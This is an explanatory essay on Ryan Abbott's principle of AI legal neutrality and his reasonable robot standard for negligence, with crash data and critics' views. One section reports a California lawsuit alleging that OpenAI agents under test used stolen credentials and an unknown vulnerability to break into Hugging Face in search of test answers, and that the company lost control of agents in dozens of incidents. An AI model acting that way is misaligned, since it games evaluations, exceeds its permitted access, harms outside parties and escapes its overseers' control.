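# Ryan Abbott's reasonable robot standard and the principle of AI legal neutrality

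## The principle of AI legal neutrality and the law it would change

AI legal neutrality is the principle that the law should not, by default, discriminate between the behaviour of artificial intelligence and the behaviour of people. It was proposed by Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey who is also a physician and a patent attorney. He leads the Artificial Inventor Project, which files patent applications for inventions that have no traditional human inventor. His best-known use of the principle is in accident law, where he argues that once machines are much safer than people at a task such as driving, courts should judge a person who causes harm by what a machine would have done. He calls this the reasonable robot standard.

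Abbott developed the argument one field at a time. His 2016 article "I Think, Therefore I Invent" dealt with patents and creative computers. In 2018, "The Reasonable Computer" (Abbott, 2018) dealt with accidents, and "Should Robots Pay Taxes?", written with Bret Bogenschneider, dealt with tax. A 2019 article with Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher at Surrey, added criminal law. Abbott's book *The Reasonable Robot* (Abbott, 2020), published in June 2020, brought all four fields under the principle of AI legal neutrality.

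### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Abbott's proposals on accidents concern tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Tort law has several aims, including fairness and spreading losses, but Abbott builds on the one lawyers dispute least, which is reducing accidents. Liability moves the cost of an injury from the victim to whoever caused it, which gives people a financial reason to take care.

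Most accident claims are negligence claims. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. To decide whether there was a breach, the court compares what the defendant did with what a hypothetical reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. A defendant who meets this standard of care generally owes nothing, however bad the injury. In American trials, the jury has a large part in deciding what the standard requires.

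A federal appeals court expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. Reasonable care requires the precaution when B is less than P times L. Suppose a delivery firm could fit its vans with a braking sensor for $300 per van per year, and the sensor would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $500,000 injury. P times L is $500, so a firm that goes without the sensor is negligent if the accident happens. If the sensor costs $800, going without it is reasonable, and the victim bears the loss.

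Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The rule covers certain dangerous activities, such as blasting and hazardous waste disposal. A crop-dusting company, for example, may have to compensate a bystander it harms even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The most important modern use of strict liability is in product liability, where American courts took about half a century to adopt it. They started from the principle of "let the buyer beware". Manufacturers had a further defence because the customer's contract was usually with a dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a motorist was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. New York's highest court held that the maker of such a foreseeably dangerous product owes a duty of care to its users, even if they have no contract with the maker. This allowed MacPherson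 to sue Buick, but only for carelessness. The Supreme Court of California removed that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. The rule spread across the country within the decade and covers every supplier in the chain, including retailers. Its defenders reasoned that businesses are often best placed to prevent product injuries and can spread the cost through insurance.

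Even under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective or falsely advertised. How much product liability differs from negligence depends a good deal on what courts count as a defect.

### The principle and its limits

A pedestrian hit by a human driver has a claim in negligence, but one hit in the same way by a self-driving car has a claim against its manufacturer in product liability. In the introduction to *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott generalises from such contrasts to the principle that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior." The word "behavior" limits the comparison to acts and leaves open what sort of thing the actor is.

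Abbott calls the principle "an appropriate default" that good reasons can displace, and he expects that differences between AI and people will sometimes call for different rules. He says it must not come at the expense of transparency or accountability. Its purpose is to promote human welfare by helping each branch of law achieve its own goals. He also separates it from the moral rule against discrimination, which protects people as a matter of fairness. In his view, an AI lacks humanlike consciousness and interests and does not morally deserve anything. The Law Gazette's review of *The Reasonable Robot* also notes his concession that treating people and machines identically would be undesirable, even if it made lawyers' work easier. Summaries tend to omit these qualifications. Brown Neri Smith & Khan, the law firm where Abbott is a partner, describes neutrality only as the idea that legal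 outcomes should depend on behaviour and not on whether the actor is human.

AI legal neutrality is easily confused with legal personality for AI, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name, such as owning property, making contracts and answering lawsuits. Abbott's book does not advocate legal personality for AI. He compares AI with corporations, which have legal rights only because those rights make human commerce more efficient, and which belong to "our legal community but not our moral community". He would grant an AI some legal capacity on the same terms, for example if self-driving cars needed to hold insurance policies directly so that injured pedestrians could collect. His tort proposal does not require this. The court would ask whether the machine's act fell below the standard of a reasonable person. If it did, the manufacturer would pay, because the machine has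 no money and the threat of a lawsuit does not influence it.

Technology neutrality is an older principle of regulation than AI legal neutrality. Legislators who follow it write rules in terms of functions or results, so that the rules work fairly across different technologies, including ones not yet invented. The European Union made it a guiding principle of its telecommunications law in 2002. Technology neutrality concerns how the law treats one technology relative to another, whereas Abbott's principle concerns how it treats a technology relative to a person. A law can therefore be technology-neutral and still treat machines and people unequally. Abbott's main example of this unequal treatment is product liability, which applies to kettles, ladders and self-driving cars alike.

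Abbott's principle would remove legal advantages for both people and machines. By his account, tort law favours people. If a human and a machine operator cost a business the same and differ only in liability, the business will prefer the human, because the machine is subject to strict liability, which is easier to establish than negligence. The machine's supplier usually bears that liability first, but it can pass the cost on in its prices. Tax law gives machines an advantage, because a company that replaces an employee with a chatbot stops paying wage taxes. The chatbot can therefore be cheaper after tax even if it costs slightly more before, and removing this advantage would help human workers.

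### Mines, weapons and crimes

The book's introduction gives two cases in which neutrality should give way. Safety may favour automating hazardous mining even where a person may be more efficient than a machine. In war, an AI may be more efficient at finding and eliminating targets, but there "could be other reasons" not to let it make life-and-death decisions.

These exceptions are very different. A human miner looks more efficient than a machine only if the miner's injuries aren't counted. When they are, the machine is better for human welfare, which is the justification for neutrality. The law may not need an exception here, because a rule that makes mine owners pay for every injury to a worker is neutral on its face, and its cost falls on the owners who send people underground.

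The weapons case cannot be resolved this way, because the machine may do better than a person on the outcomes that count. In *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* (2025), Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, observes that a ban on AI kill decisions is hard to defend on utilitarian grounds, since such systems might comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. He explains that many people would still forbid them because they believe morality requires a human being to take responsibility for the choice. He reasons similarly about judges and public officials, whose decisions are legitimate partly because citizens can hold the decision-maker to account. If he is right, the exceptions to AI legal neutrality cover much of government as well as the battlefield. It also follows that a principle that measures laws by their effect on welfare already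 takes a moral position, which supporters of these bans reject. Abbott allows for bans justified by "other reasons", but those reasons must come from outside the principle.

Literal neutrality would have its strangest result in criminal law, where it seems to require punishing a machine for what would be a crime in a person. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the Random Darknet Shopper, a program in a Swiss art project that spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online market and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Prosecutors in such a case could look to the people behind the program. The article is mainly about what it calls Hard AI Crimes, in which no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. For these, Abbott and Sarch find a coherent case for punishing the AI itself, since the law already convicts corporations by attributing mental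 states to them, and a conviction could deter others and express condemnation of the harm. They still reject the idea because it would need radical legal changes, could reduce public trust in the law, and might lead to rights for AI, as they think liability did for corporations. They prefer new negligence offences for people who design, test or operate AI badly, together with a "Responsible Person" who answers for each system, by default the manufacturer or supplier if it is a commercial product. Wider civil liability could supplement both. Abbott (2020), in the book's chapter *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, comes to the same conclusion. The argument rests on the costs and benefits of punishing AI rather than on neutrality.

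### Whether the default decides anything

Reviewers noticed how much the principle leaves open. Conklin (2020), in *The Reasonable Robot Standard*, praised the book because Abbott is not dogmatic and sometimes offers competing solutions. Christian Mammen, who leads the US intellectual property litigation practice at Womble Bond Dickinson according to IPWatchdog, was more doubtful. Practice Source's *Book Review*, a short notice of his piece, reports his view that neutrality might be problematic but that lawyers should heed Abbott's wake-up call. It does not include his reasoning.

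Chesterman, who reviewed the book for the International and Comparative Law Quarterly (Chesterman (2021), in *The Reasonable Robot*), later called Abbott's principle of AI legal neutrality "provocatively simple" and found that Abbott quickly abandons it (Chesterman (2023)). In Chesterman's reading, Abbott neither seeks personality for AI nor applies the standards of AI to human conduct, so the thesis amounts to examining each area of activity to see whether its law should change. Chesterman thinks this sensible enough, but it leaves out the new general rules that he believes AI requires, above all to secure human control and transparency.

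Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Abbott does propose applying the standards of AI to human conduct. The book's introduction proposes that courts hold human drivers to the standard of self-driving cars, and the 2018 article had already proposed the same. The point about personality is also weak, since a principle about behaviour does not entail personality. The criticism that the important questions are decided case by case is much better founded, and Abbott's own proposals support it.

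If the complaint is that people are liable for accidents in negligence and machines in strict liability, the law could achieve neutrality either by moving machines into negligence or by making human drivers strictly liable too. Abbott chooses the first because he expects it to speed the adoption of safer machines and so prevent accidents, which is the aim of tort law rather than a consequence of neutrality. He also limits the change to cases where automation is likely to improve safety. He deliberately keeps the unequal treatment in other cases. Similarly, a legislature could make tax neutral by either abolishing payroll taxes or withdrawing the tax advantages of machines.

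Insofar as the book answers this criticism, Abbott accepts most of it. He says that neutrality is not meant to be dispositive and that no single legal change will solve matters in every area, so someone has to work out what AI changes in each field and how the law should respond. He values neutral treatment because it helps the law reach its existing goals. Abbott and Chesterman are also closer on the missing general rules than the criticism suggests. In a review of Chesterman's book *We, the Robots?*, Abbott (2022) describes its call for a guarantee of transparency and a norm of human control, and judges its regulatory road map "one worth following".

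As a default, AI legal neutrality still requires legislators and judges to justify any rule that treats a machine and a person differently for the same act. The fact that the law has always put products in a separate category is not a sufficient reason, but sometimes there is one. The courts that adopted strict product liability in the 1960s did so because manufacturers can usually prevent defects and insure against them better than their customers can. A company that sells self-driving cars is in much the same position.

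## Negligence instead of product liability for harm caused by AI

Abbott accepts that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to make safer products, but he would still apply negligence instead of product liability to harm caused by some machines. He starts from the premise that the law is stricter on machines than on people, which makes machines more expensive and slows their adoption. Some machines are, or soon will be, safer than the people they would replace, so delaying their adoption means more accidents and more deaths.

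### Three crane accidents

The proposal covers only computer tortfeasors. Abbott explains this category with three accidents on a building site. In the first, a crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The crane was the operator's tool, so the operator, and possibly the employer, is liable in negligence. In the second, the operator does everything right, but the crane tips over onto the passer-by, and its manufacturer and retailer are strictly liable. In the third, the tortfeasor is a computer running an unmanned crane, which mistakes the drop-off point and drops the frame.

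Present law treats an unmanned crane that causes an accident like a crane that tips over, as a defective product. Abbott would treat it like a careless operator, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same mistake. He defines a computer tortfeasor as a computer that works out for itself how to carry out a task that a person could reasonably have done. It need not have replaced anyone. If a new taxi firm uses only self-driving cars, the driving software qualifies, but the engine does not, because nobody could do an engine's work. The definition covers both software that follows fixed rules and software that has learned behaviour its programmers did not foresee, because courts would struggle to tell such designs apart and a pedestrian's injury is the same either way.

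### From the safety claim to the payment

Strict liability applies unless the supplier proves that its system is more likely than not safer on average than a person. Abbott puts the burden of proof on the supplier because encouraging automation while people are still safer would cause accidents.

The comparison covers all accidents, not just the kind that happened. Suppose self-driving cars have fewer collisions than people overall but more collisions with white cars. Negligence still applies to the supplier when one of its cars hits a white car, provided that such collisions are not unusually harmful. The same holds for a car that is ten times safer than a person on average but only half as safe as a person in the rain. An owner who lets it drive in the rain has made a bad choice, but may not have known that, and the supplier had no say in it. The supplier could warn against driving in the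 rain or build in a lock that prevents it.

The injured person can challenge the safety claim with real crash data. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death per 200 million miles, but its cars cause one per 50 million, so strict liability applies again. Abbott considered letting suppliers keep the negligence rule as long as they believed their predictions in good faith, but rejected the idea because it would give them less reason to monitor their products properly.

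Once the supplier has proved its case, the court compares the machine's act with what a reasonable person would have done, and how well the supplier designed the machine no longer matters. This protects many victims in situations that the machine handles poorly. If a careful driver would have avoided a collision in the rain, the supplier pays. It also pays if a diagnostic program misses a lung cancer that a physician should have found, however good the program is at finding other diseases.

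Under Abbott's proposal, product liability rules would still determine who pays. These rules already divide losses among firms that jointly design, build and distribute a product, and the firms can reallocate the cost by contract. If a person and a machine are both at fault, as when a driver watches a film while the software fails to detect a lorry, the person and the manufacturer can both be liable. Abbott rejects making the owner pay instead, because owners may be the most likely victims and manufacturers are best placed to improve safety.

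### How strict product liability is in practice

Abbott's first premise is weaker than it seems because product liability is not always strict. American courts apply strict liability to manufacturing flaws, where one item departs from its intended design. A self-driving car's errors usually come from software that the whole fleet shares, so they are design problems. Many courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

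Bryan Casey, then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, goes further in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) and argues that existing fault law is enough. He points out that both negligence and design-defect claims require fault, and that courts can infer fault from the circumstances of an accident without finding a faulty line of code. Automated vehicles make this easier by recording what happened around them. The automated system was at fault in two of the 86 California accidents he examined, and he found no report that any of the 86 had gone to trial.

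Oscar Nilsson's lawsuit resembles Abbott's proposal because his complaint accused a self-driving car itself of driving negligently, although the defendant was General Motors. In December 2017, a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, abandoned a lane change in San Francisco and clipped Nilsson, who was riding a motorcycle. The parties soon settled, so the court never ruled on the theory.

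If design-defect law already depends on fault, Abbott's rule would relax liability for some accidents and tighten it for others. Suppose a child runs out too late for any human driver to stop, but better software, available at a reasonable price, would have stopped the car. Today the child's family could argue that the design was defective, but under Abbott's rule they would lose because the car did as well as a reasonable person. If instead the car hits a parked lorry that any careful driver would have seen, and no better design existed at the time, a design-defect claim might fail, but Abbott's rule would make the supplier pay. Whether suppliers would save money overall depends on how many accidents of each kind their machines have.

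### Whether liability slows adoption

Even where the law is stricter on machines, a safe machine may cost less in damages than a person does. Suppose human drivers cause ten accidents over a given distance, and courts find carelessness in six. A machine that is ten times safer causes one. Even if the supplier is always liable, it pays for one accident, while the drivers would have paid for six. Switching to negligence could save the supplier at most the cost of that one accident. This saving shrinks as the machine gets safer, so the reform gives the least help to the machines that would save the most lives.

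Abbott has some evidence that liability affects innovation. He cites the economist Amy Finkelstein on the American vaccine injury fund, which encouraged vaccine development by relieving manufacturers of liability. But the fund also compensates injured patients, which a switch to negligence would not do.

Chesterman has seen no slowdown in AI research. This is only partial evidence against Abbott, whose premise also concerns adoption, because customers can hesitate to adopt AI even while research continues. The growth of robotaxis is more relevant. According to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Adoption might have been even faster under a more lenient rule. But the setbacks they describe came from a loss of public confidence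 after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise car later dragged one. A rule that left more victims uncompensated could reduce public confidence further.

### What the crash figures establish

In 2018 Abbott relied partly on Tesla's report of one death in about 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, compared with about one per 100 million miles for human drivers. A single death cannot establish a rate. Casey adds that Autopilot was not ultimately responsible for controlling the car, since the driver was supposed to supervise the system.

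Much better evidence now exists for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Because companies have to report far more minor bumps than people do, the researchers read the accounts of 736 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or possibly met that test in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two such crashes.

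The study found no fatal crashes by Waymo, but this is weak evidence about deaths because human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive. For the broader injury figure, it also adjusts for unreported crashes.

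Waymo could therefore probably meet Abbott's burden of proof in the cities it serves. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The results do not apply to other companies, most of which publish few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to. Without mileage, an injured person could not use crash data to refute a supplier's safety claim, so Abbott's rule would have to require suppliers to disclose their mileage.

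Abbott's threshold is also ambiguous, which matters when applying it to the data. He sometimes requires a machine to be safer than a reasonable person, and sometimes safer on average than a person. The human averages in both comparisons include drunk and distracted drivers, whom no court would call reasonable. Waymo has modelled an attentive, sober driver for other research, but the crash rate of such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they cover, so for now courts would have to use the easier threshold, the average person.

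### More machines or better machines

Abbott defends weaker incentives for suppliers with a calculation in which a human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a machine causes one per billion. If each drives ten billion miles, the human causes 100 deaths and the machine causes 10. Making the machine ten times safer would save nine lives, reducing the total from 110 to 101. Replacing the human with a second, unimproved machine would save 90 lives, reducing the total to 20.

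The calculation compares two very large changes, neither of which a new liability rule would produce, so small changes are more informative. The following example is not Abbott's, but it uses the same two rates of 10 and 1 deaths per billion miles. When machines drive half of all miles, the average is 5.5 deaths per billion. Suppose a more lenient rule raises their share to 51% but also makes suppliers less careful. Human drivers now account for 4.9 of those deaths, so the gain disappears if machines account for 0.6, which requires their death rate to rise by 18%. The rise needed to cancel one extra percentage point of adoption is 82% when machines drive 10% of miles, but only 10% when they drive 90%.

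Abbott's trade is therefore best while machines are rare, and it also depends on how much safer they are than people. With the crash rates that Teoh and colleagues found, a rise of about 4% in the machine crash rate would cancel the benefit of the extra percentage point of adoption when adoption is at 50%. But driverless cars still cover far less than 1% of the miles people drive, and at that level almost any switch to a safer machine is worthwhile, if the liability rule causes the switch.

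Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would free manufacturers from design-defect liability once their autonomous vehicles are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Casey objects that this would remove the pressure to improve while about 20,000 Americans a year still died on the roads. His objection partly applies to Abbott's rule. A careless act would still cost the supplier money, but suppliers would have no incentive under the rule to prevent accidents that a reasonable person could not have avoided, at least until courts judge machines against other machines, as Abbott eventually wants.

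### The victims who would go unpaid

Abbott concedes that victims would find it harder to recover damages. He answers that most consumers would rather avoid an injury than improve their chances of compensation, and that they can buy insurance. This argument is reasonable for someone who buys a self-driving car but less convincing for a pedestrian, who may be uninsured and who bears the loss so that other people can have cheaper machines.

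Pinchas Huberman, a tort theorist, argues from corrective justice, the view that tort law exists to make whoever wrongs another person repair that wrong. On this view, reducing accidents elsewhere does not repair the wrong done to an injured person. And if a court found a machine's act careless and made a blameless supplier pay, it would be unclear whose wrong the court was correcting. Abbott starts from accident prevention instead, so crash data cannot settle their disagreement about the purpose of tort law.

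Subsidising the adoption of safer machines would answer the complaint about unpaid victims. Abbott lists research grants, tax relief and vouchers for buyers, modelled on an American programme that gave people $3,500 to $4,500 for trading in old cars. He prefers the negligence rule partly because it needs no public money, but it saves that money by leaving some of the cost with injured people. If safer machines benefit everyone, a subsidy that leaves victims' claims intact seems fairer.

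### Other tests, and the law in late 2026

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, shares Abbott's worry that strict liability discourages innovation, but thinks comparing AI with people sets too low a standard. Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, because too few systems exist. He would call a system negligent if it causes injuries more often than the average for all actors doing the same work, both human and AI. With the rates above, this average is 5.5 deaths per billion miles when machines drive half the miles and 1.9 when they drive 90%. The standard therefore tightens as AI spreads, and a new system that causes 3 deaths per billion miles would meet it at 50% but not at 90%.

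Abbott uses accident rates only to choose the liability rule, and then looks at what the machine did. Diamantis uses the rate itself to decide whether the system is negligent. Under his rule, a system with a good record could escape negligence liability even after hitting a pedestrian in plain view. Abbott's rule handles that case better, although Diamantis's gives suppliers a clearer reason to keep improving.

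Both tests suit driving, where there are many similar accidents to count. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey doubt that any single approach will work for all AI, and argue that the choice among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should depend on the setting and the type of harm. They also think the obscurity of AI systems is less of an obstacle than many scholars suppose, because courts can often judge conduct or design without knowing how a system reached its decision. Their approach would allow Abbott's rule for driverless cars without extending it to chatbots.

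American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. When Casey wrote in 2019, they had generally refused to apply product liability to software, sometimes because they saw it as a service or as a set of ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app over her son's death, but only where the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas its chatbot expressed. This early ruling does not bind other courts. Where courts do not treat software as a product, the victim may have to prove negligence anyway, and the unequal treatment Abbott objects to largely disappears.

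The European Union has taken the opposite approach to Abbott's. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one once the claimant shows it is likely. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and has no exception for machines that are safer than people.

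### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking the platform over roughly two and a half days in July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

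California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

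The agents seem to be computer tortfeasors, since they chose their own methods for work that human security testers also do. But OpenAI would struggle to prove that they are safer on average than people. Nobody records how often human testers break into an outside company by mistake, and it is unclear whether to count such break-ins per test, per hour or per tester. Without that proof, Abbott's rule would apply strict product liability, which also fits badly because OpenAI was testing experimental models on its own systems and had not sold them to anyone.

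Judging the agents' conduct is much easier than measuring their safety. A reasonable security tester does not use stolen credentials to enter another company's servers in search of test answers, so the act was careless under Abbott's test. A court could find this without examining OpenAI's safeguards. But California wants a judge to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. To do that, the court has to decide what precautions the company should have taken, which Abbott's test does not address.

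## Judging people by what a machine would have done

In the introduction to *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott calls the supplier's liability in negligence "the least important part of the torts story". He reasons that once machines almost never cause accidents, people will be the biggest danger on the road, and the rule for machines will hardly matter. The reasonable robot standard, which applies to people, will then matter much more. He called it the "reasonable computer" standard in 2018, and he concedes in the book that "reasonable AI" would be more accurate, though less catchy. He would make a similar change to how examiners decide whether an invention is too obvious to patent.

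Abbott's accounts differ on when people should be judged by the machine's standard. In *Reasonable Robots*, his book's chapter on accidents, Abbott (2020) would adopt that standard once AI is safer than a person and automation is practicable, as he had proposed in 2018. The book's introduction describes a later stage, at which almost any accident a person causes would be negligent by comparison with a machine. Waymo's driverless cars may already have reached the first stage in some cities, but probably not the second.

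### From the haystack to the highway

The argument starts from an English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) retells the facts. Menlove built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, but he said he would chance it and built a chimney inside the stack. The hay caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. Menlove pleaded that he wasn't intelligent enough to have known better. The court held him to ordinary prudence anyway, because a standard that followed each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

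Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice, defended this rule in 1881. He wrote that the courts of Heaven may make allowances for a man who is "born hasty and awkward", but that the man's slips trouble his neighbours as much as if he had been careless. Abbott also cites *Roberts v. Ring* (1919), in which a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing ran over a seven-year-old boy. The Minnesota court held the driver liable because a reasonable driver could have stopped.

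Negligence already works almost like strict liability for people whose best efforts may not be enough to meet its standard. Abbott thinks the same reasoning will apply to everyone else once machines drive so well that a driver who is now above average becomes below average by comparison.

The precedents do not fully support Abbott in holding people to a standard that no human can meet. Holmes set the standard at what an average man of ordinary intelligence and prudence would do, which most people can manage. He also made an exception for people with a "distinct defect", and American law makes another for children. The inability to react as fast as a machine seems closer to a distinct defect than to haste, because everybody has the limitation and nobody can overcome it by trying harder. *Vaughan* therefore supports holding a defendant to a standard he cannot meet only when other people can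 meet it. To justify going further, Abbott has to rely on the benefits of the rule.

### A child 150 feet ahead

In Abbott's main example, a person driving at 40 miles per hour on dry pavement hits a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead. At trial, the child's lawyer shows that the same model of car, driven by software, stops in about 100 feet under the same conditions. The driver is liable, and the jury does not have to decide whether she was distracted.

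Even a careful driver could hit the child. Suppose a car is traveling at 40 miles per hour, or about 59 feet per second, and needs 80 feet to brake, whoever is driving. Suppose also that a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and software takes 0.3 seconds. With the person driving, the car travels 88 feet before braking and needs 168 feet to stop, so it hits the child at about 19 miles per hour. With the software driving, it travels 18 feet before braking and stops after 98 feet, well short of the child.

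Under current law, the case depends on how quickly a reasonable driver reacts. With these values, a driver who reacts within 1.2 seconds stops in time. If the jury thinks 1.5 seconds is reasonable, the child's family recovers nothing.

Abbott says his standard would make people "essentially strictly liable" for the accidents they cause. In this example, however, it changes the result only if the child appears between 98 and 168 feet ahead. Beyond 168 feet, a reasonable person would have stopped too. Within 98 feet, the software would also have hit the child, so the driver is not liable. The standard comes closer to strict liability if the machine also detects danger earlier, and Abbott expects machines' sensors and cameras to surpass human sight.

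### The four exceptions

Abbott would not apply the standard as soon as a safer machine exists. The injured person must first prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a computer could have done the task and that it was practicable for the defendant to automate it. The machine's standard does not apply in four situations:

- No such machine existed at the time of the accident.
- None was available to the defendant.
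- It was prohibitively expensive.
- An overriding reason stood against automating, such as a regulation that requires a human operator.

Cost is the hardest of these to apply. Abbott's example is a completely safe Tesla that costs $1 million, which no court should expect consumers to buy. A $60,000 car is a harder case because only some drivers can afford it. If courts consider what an ordinary driver can afford, a poor driver becomes liable for failing to buy a car beyond her means. If they consider what this particular driver can afford, the child's compensation depends on the wealth of whoever hit her, and courts are again measuring each defendant individually, which *Vaughan* rejected. Abbott's wording supports both readings, since the injured person must show that automating was practicable "for the defendant", while the Tesla example concerns consumers in general. A driver who can't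 afford a self-driving car may also be able to take a robotaxi for a single trip, though perhaps not for every commute.

### Reconstructing the machine's driving

Abbott expects his test to be more objective than the reasonable person test, which requires jurors to imagine what a fictional person would have done. A self-driving car has a known reaction time, and computers are more predictable than people. If the defendant's car model has no self-driving version, the court can use a standard braking distance.

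This is convincing for stopping distances, which engineers can measure on a test track, but many accidents are more complicated. Self-driving systems differ, and an update can change how a system behaves. The court would have to choose a system and a software version, presumably one available on the day of the accident.

A court would also have to decide when the comparison begins. In Abbott's example, the machine takes the driver's place when the child appears, with the car already travelling at 40 miles per hour. A self-driving car might have slowed down a block earlier because parked cars hid the pavement, and so never needed to brake hard. Starting the comparison earlier makes the driver liable more often but requires more guesswork about what the machine would have detected. The manufacturer is best placed to simulate this, but it has a commercial interest in showing that its car would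 have avoided the accident.

### Black ice and the decision to drive

A less radical rule would keep the reasonable person but assume that he uses a safer machine when he can. The driver who hits the child would then be negligent because she chose to drive the car herself, no matter how quickly she braked.

Abbott rejects this rule because of how it would treat a driver who hits black ice. Suppose a self-driving car is generally ten times safer than a person but only half as safe on ice. A woman driving herself hits black ice and causes an accident that a reasonable human driver would not have avoided. Under the reasonable robot standard she is probably not liable, since the machine would probably have crashed too. Under the rival rule, Abbott argues, she is liable because self-driving cars are generally safer and she should have used one. If a court instead asks whether it was reasonable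 to drive herself on ice, it has to work out how the machine would have performed there, which is Abbott's own test, and also whether she could have known about the ice and switched the software off in time.

The case is weaker than it looks, because negligence also requires that the careless act cause the harm. If the machine would have crashed on the same ice, the decision not to use it did not cause the accident, so the driver should escape liability under the rival rule too. The two rules will therefore often lead to the same result.

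Driving on ice also reveals a gap in Abbott's standard. A driver who is texting might slide into a car that any careful person would have avoided. If a self-driving car would have hit it too, a court that compares her only with the machine has to excuse her. Courts could close the gap by holding people to the higher standard, the reasonable person's or the machine's.

### Whether best efforts should be enough

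The obvious objection is that a driver who did everything humanly possible has done nothing wrong. Abbott replies that it would be more unfair to refuse compensation to someone whom a robot would not have injured, and that victims do not care whether a person or a computer ran them over. But this reply would also justify compensating a child who appears 90 feet ahead, who is hurt just as badly but gets no compensation under Abbott's standard because a robot would have hit her too.

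Abbott has a better answer in his requirement that automation be practicable. The machine's standard applies to a driver only if she could have let a machine drive, so she did have a way to avoid the accident. But on this view she is at fault for deciding to drive, as she is under the rival rule that Abbott rejects.

It may be simpler to give up the idea of fault. Abbott does not want tort law to forbid driving, because people may value the freedom it gives them. They could continue to drive and pay for the accidents that a machine would have prevented. This resembles strict liability for blasting, which is lawful but leaves the blaster liable for harm even when he has been careful. Abbott would leave any ban to legislators, who might consider one when self-driving cars are ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers.

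Abbott predicts that insurance for human drivers would become prohibitively expensive relative to insurance for self-driving cars. The standard might add less to that difference than he expects. In the earlier example, human drivers cause ten accidents, six of them through carelessness. Holding them liable for all ten would raise their insurers' payouts by two-thirds, but the machine, which causes one accident, was already much cheaper to insure.

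### Machines judged by other machines

Abbott would judge machines by the reasonable person's standard until the machine's standard applies to people, because he does not want to hold a machine to a higher standard than a human defendant. In some industries that change could take decades. After it, he would apply the machine's standard to machines too. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, for example, the court could consider how quickly self-driving Volvos stop.

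Abbott leaves open whether the benchmark should be the industry's customary, average or safest technology. Suppose three equally common cars stop from 40 miles per hour in 90, 100 and 125 feet, an average of 105. A child runs out 95 feet ahead, and only the first car could stop in time. If the safest car sets the standard, the makers of the other two would be liable for hitting her. If the average sets it, neither would be liable, because a car that needs 105 feet to stop would also have hit her. The safest-car rule gives manufacturers more reason to improve, but a company with a small technical lead could make all its competitors liable for accidents they do not yet know how to prevent.

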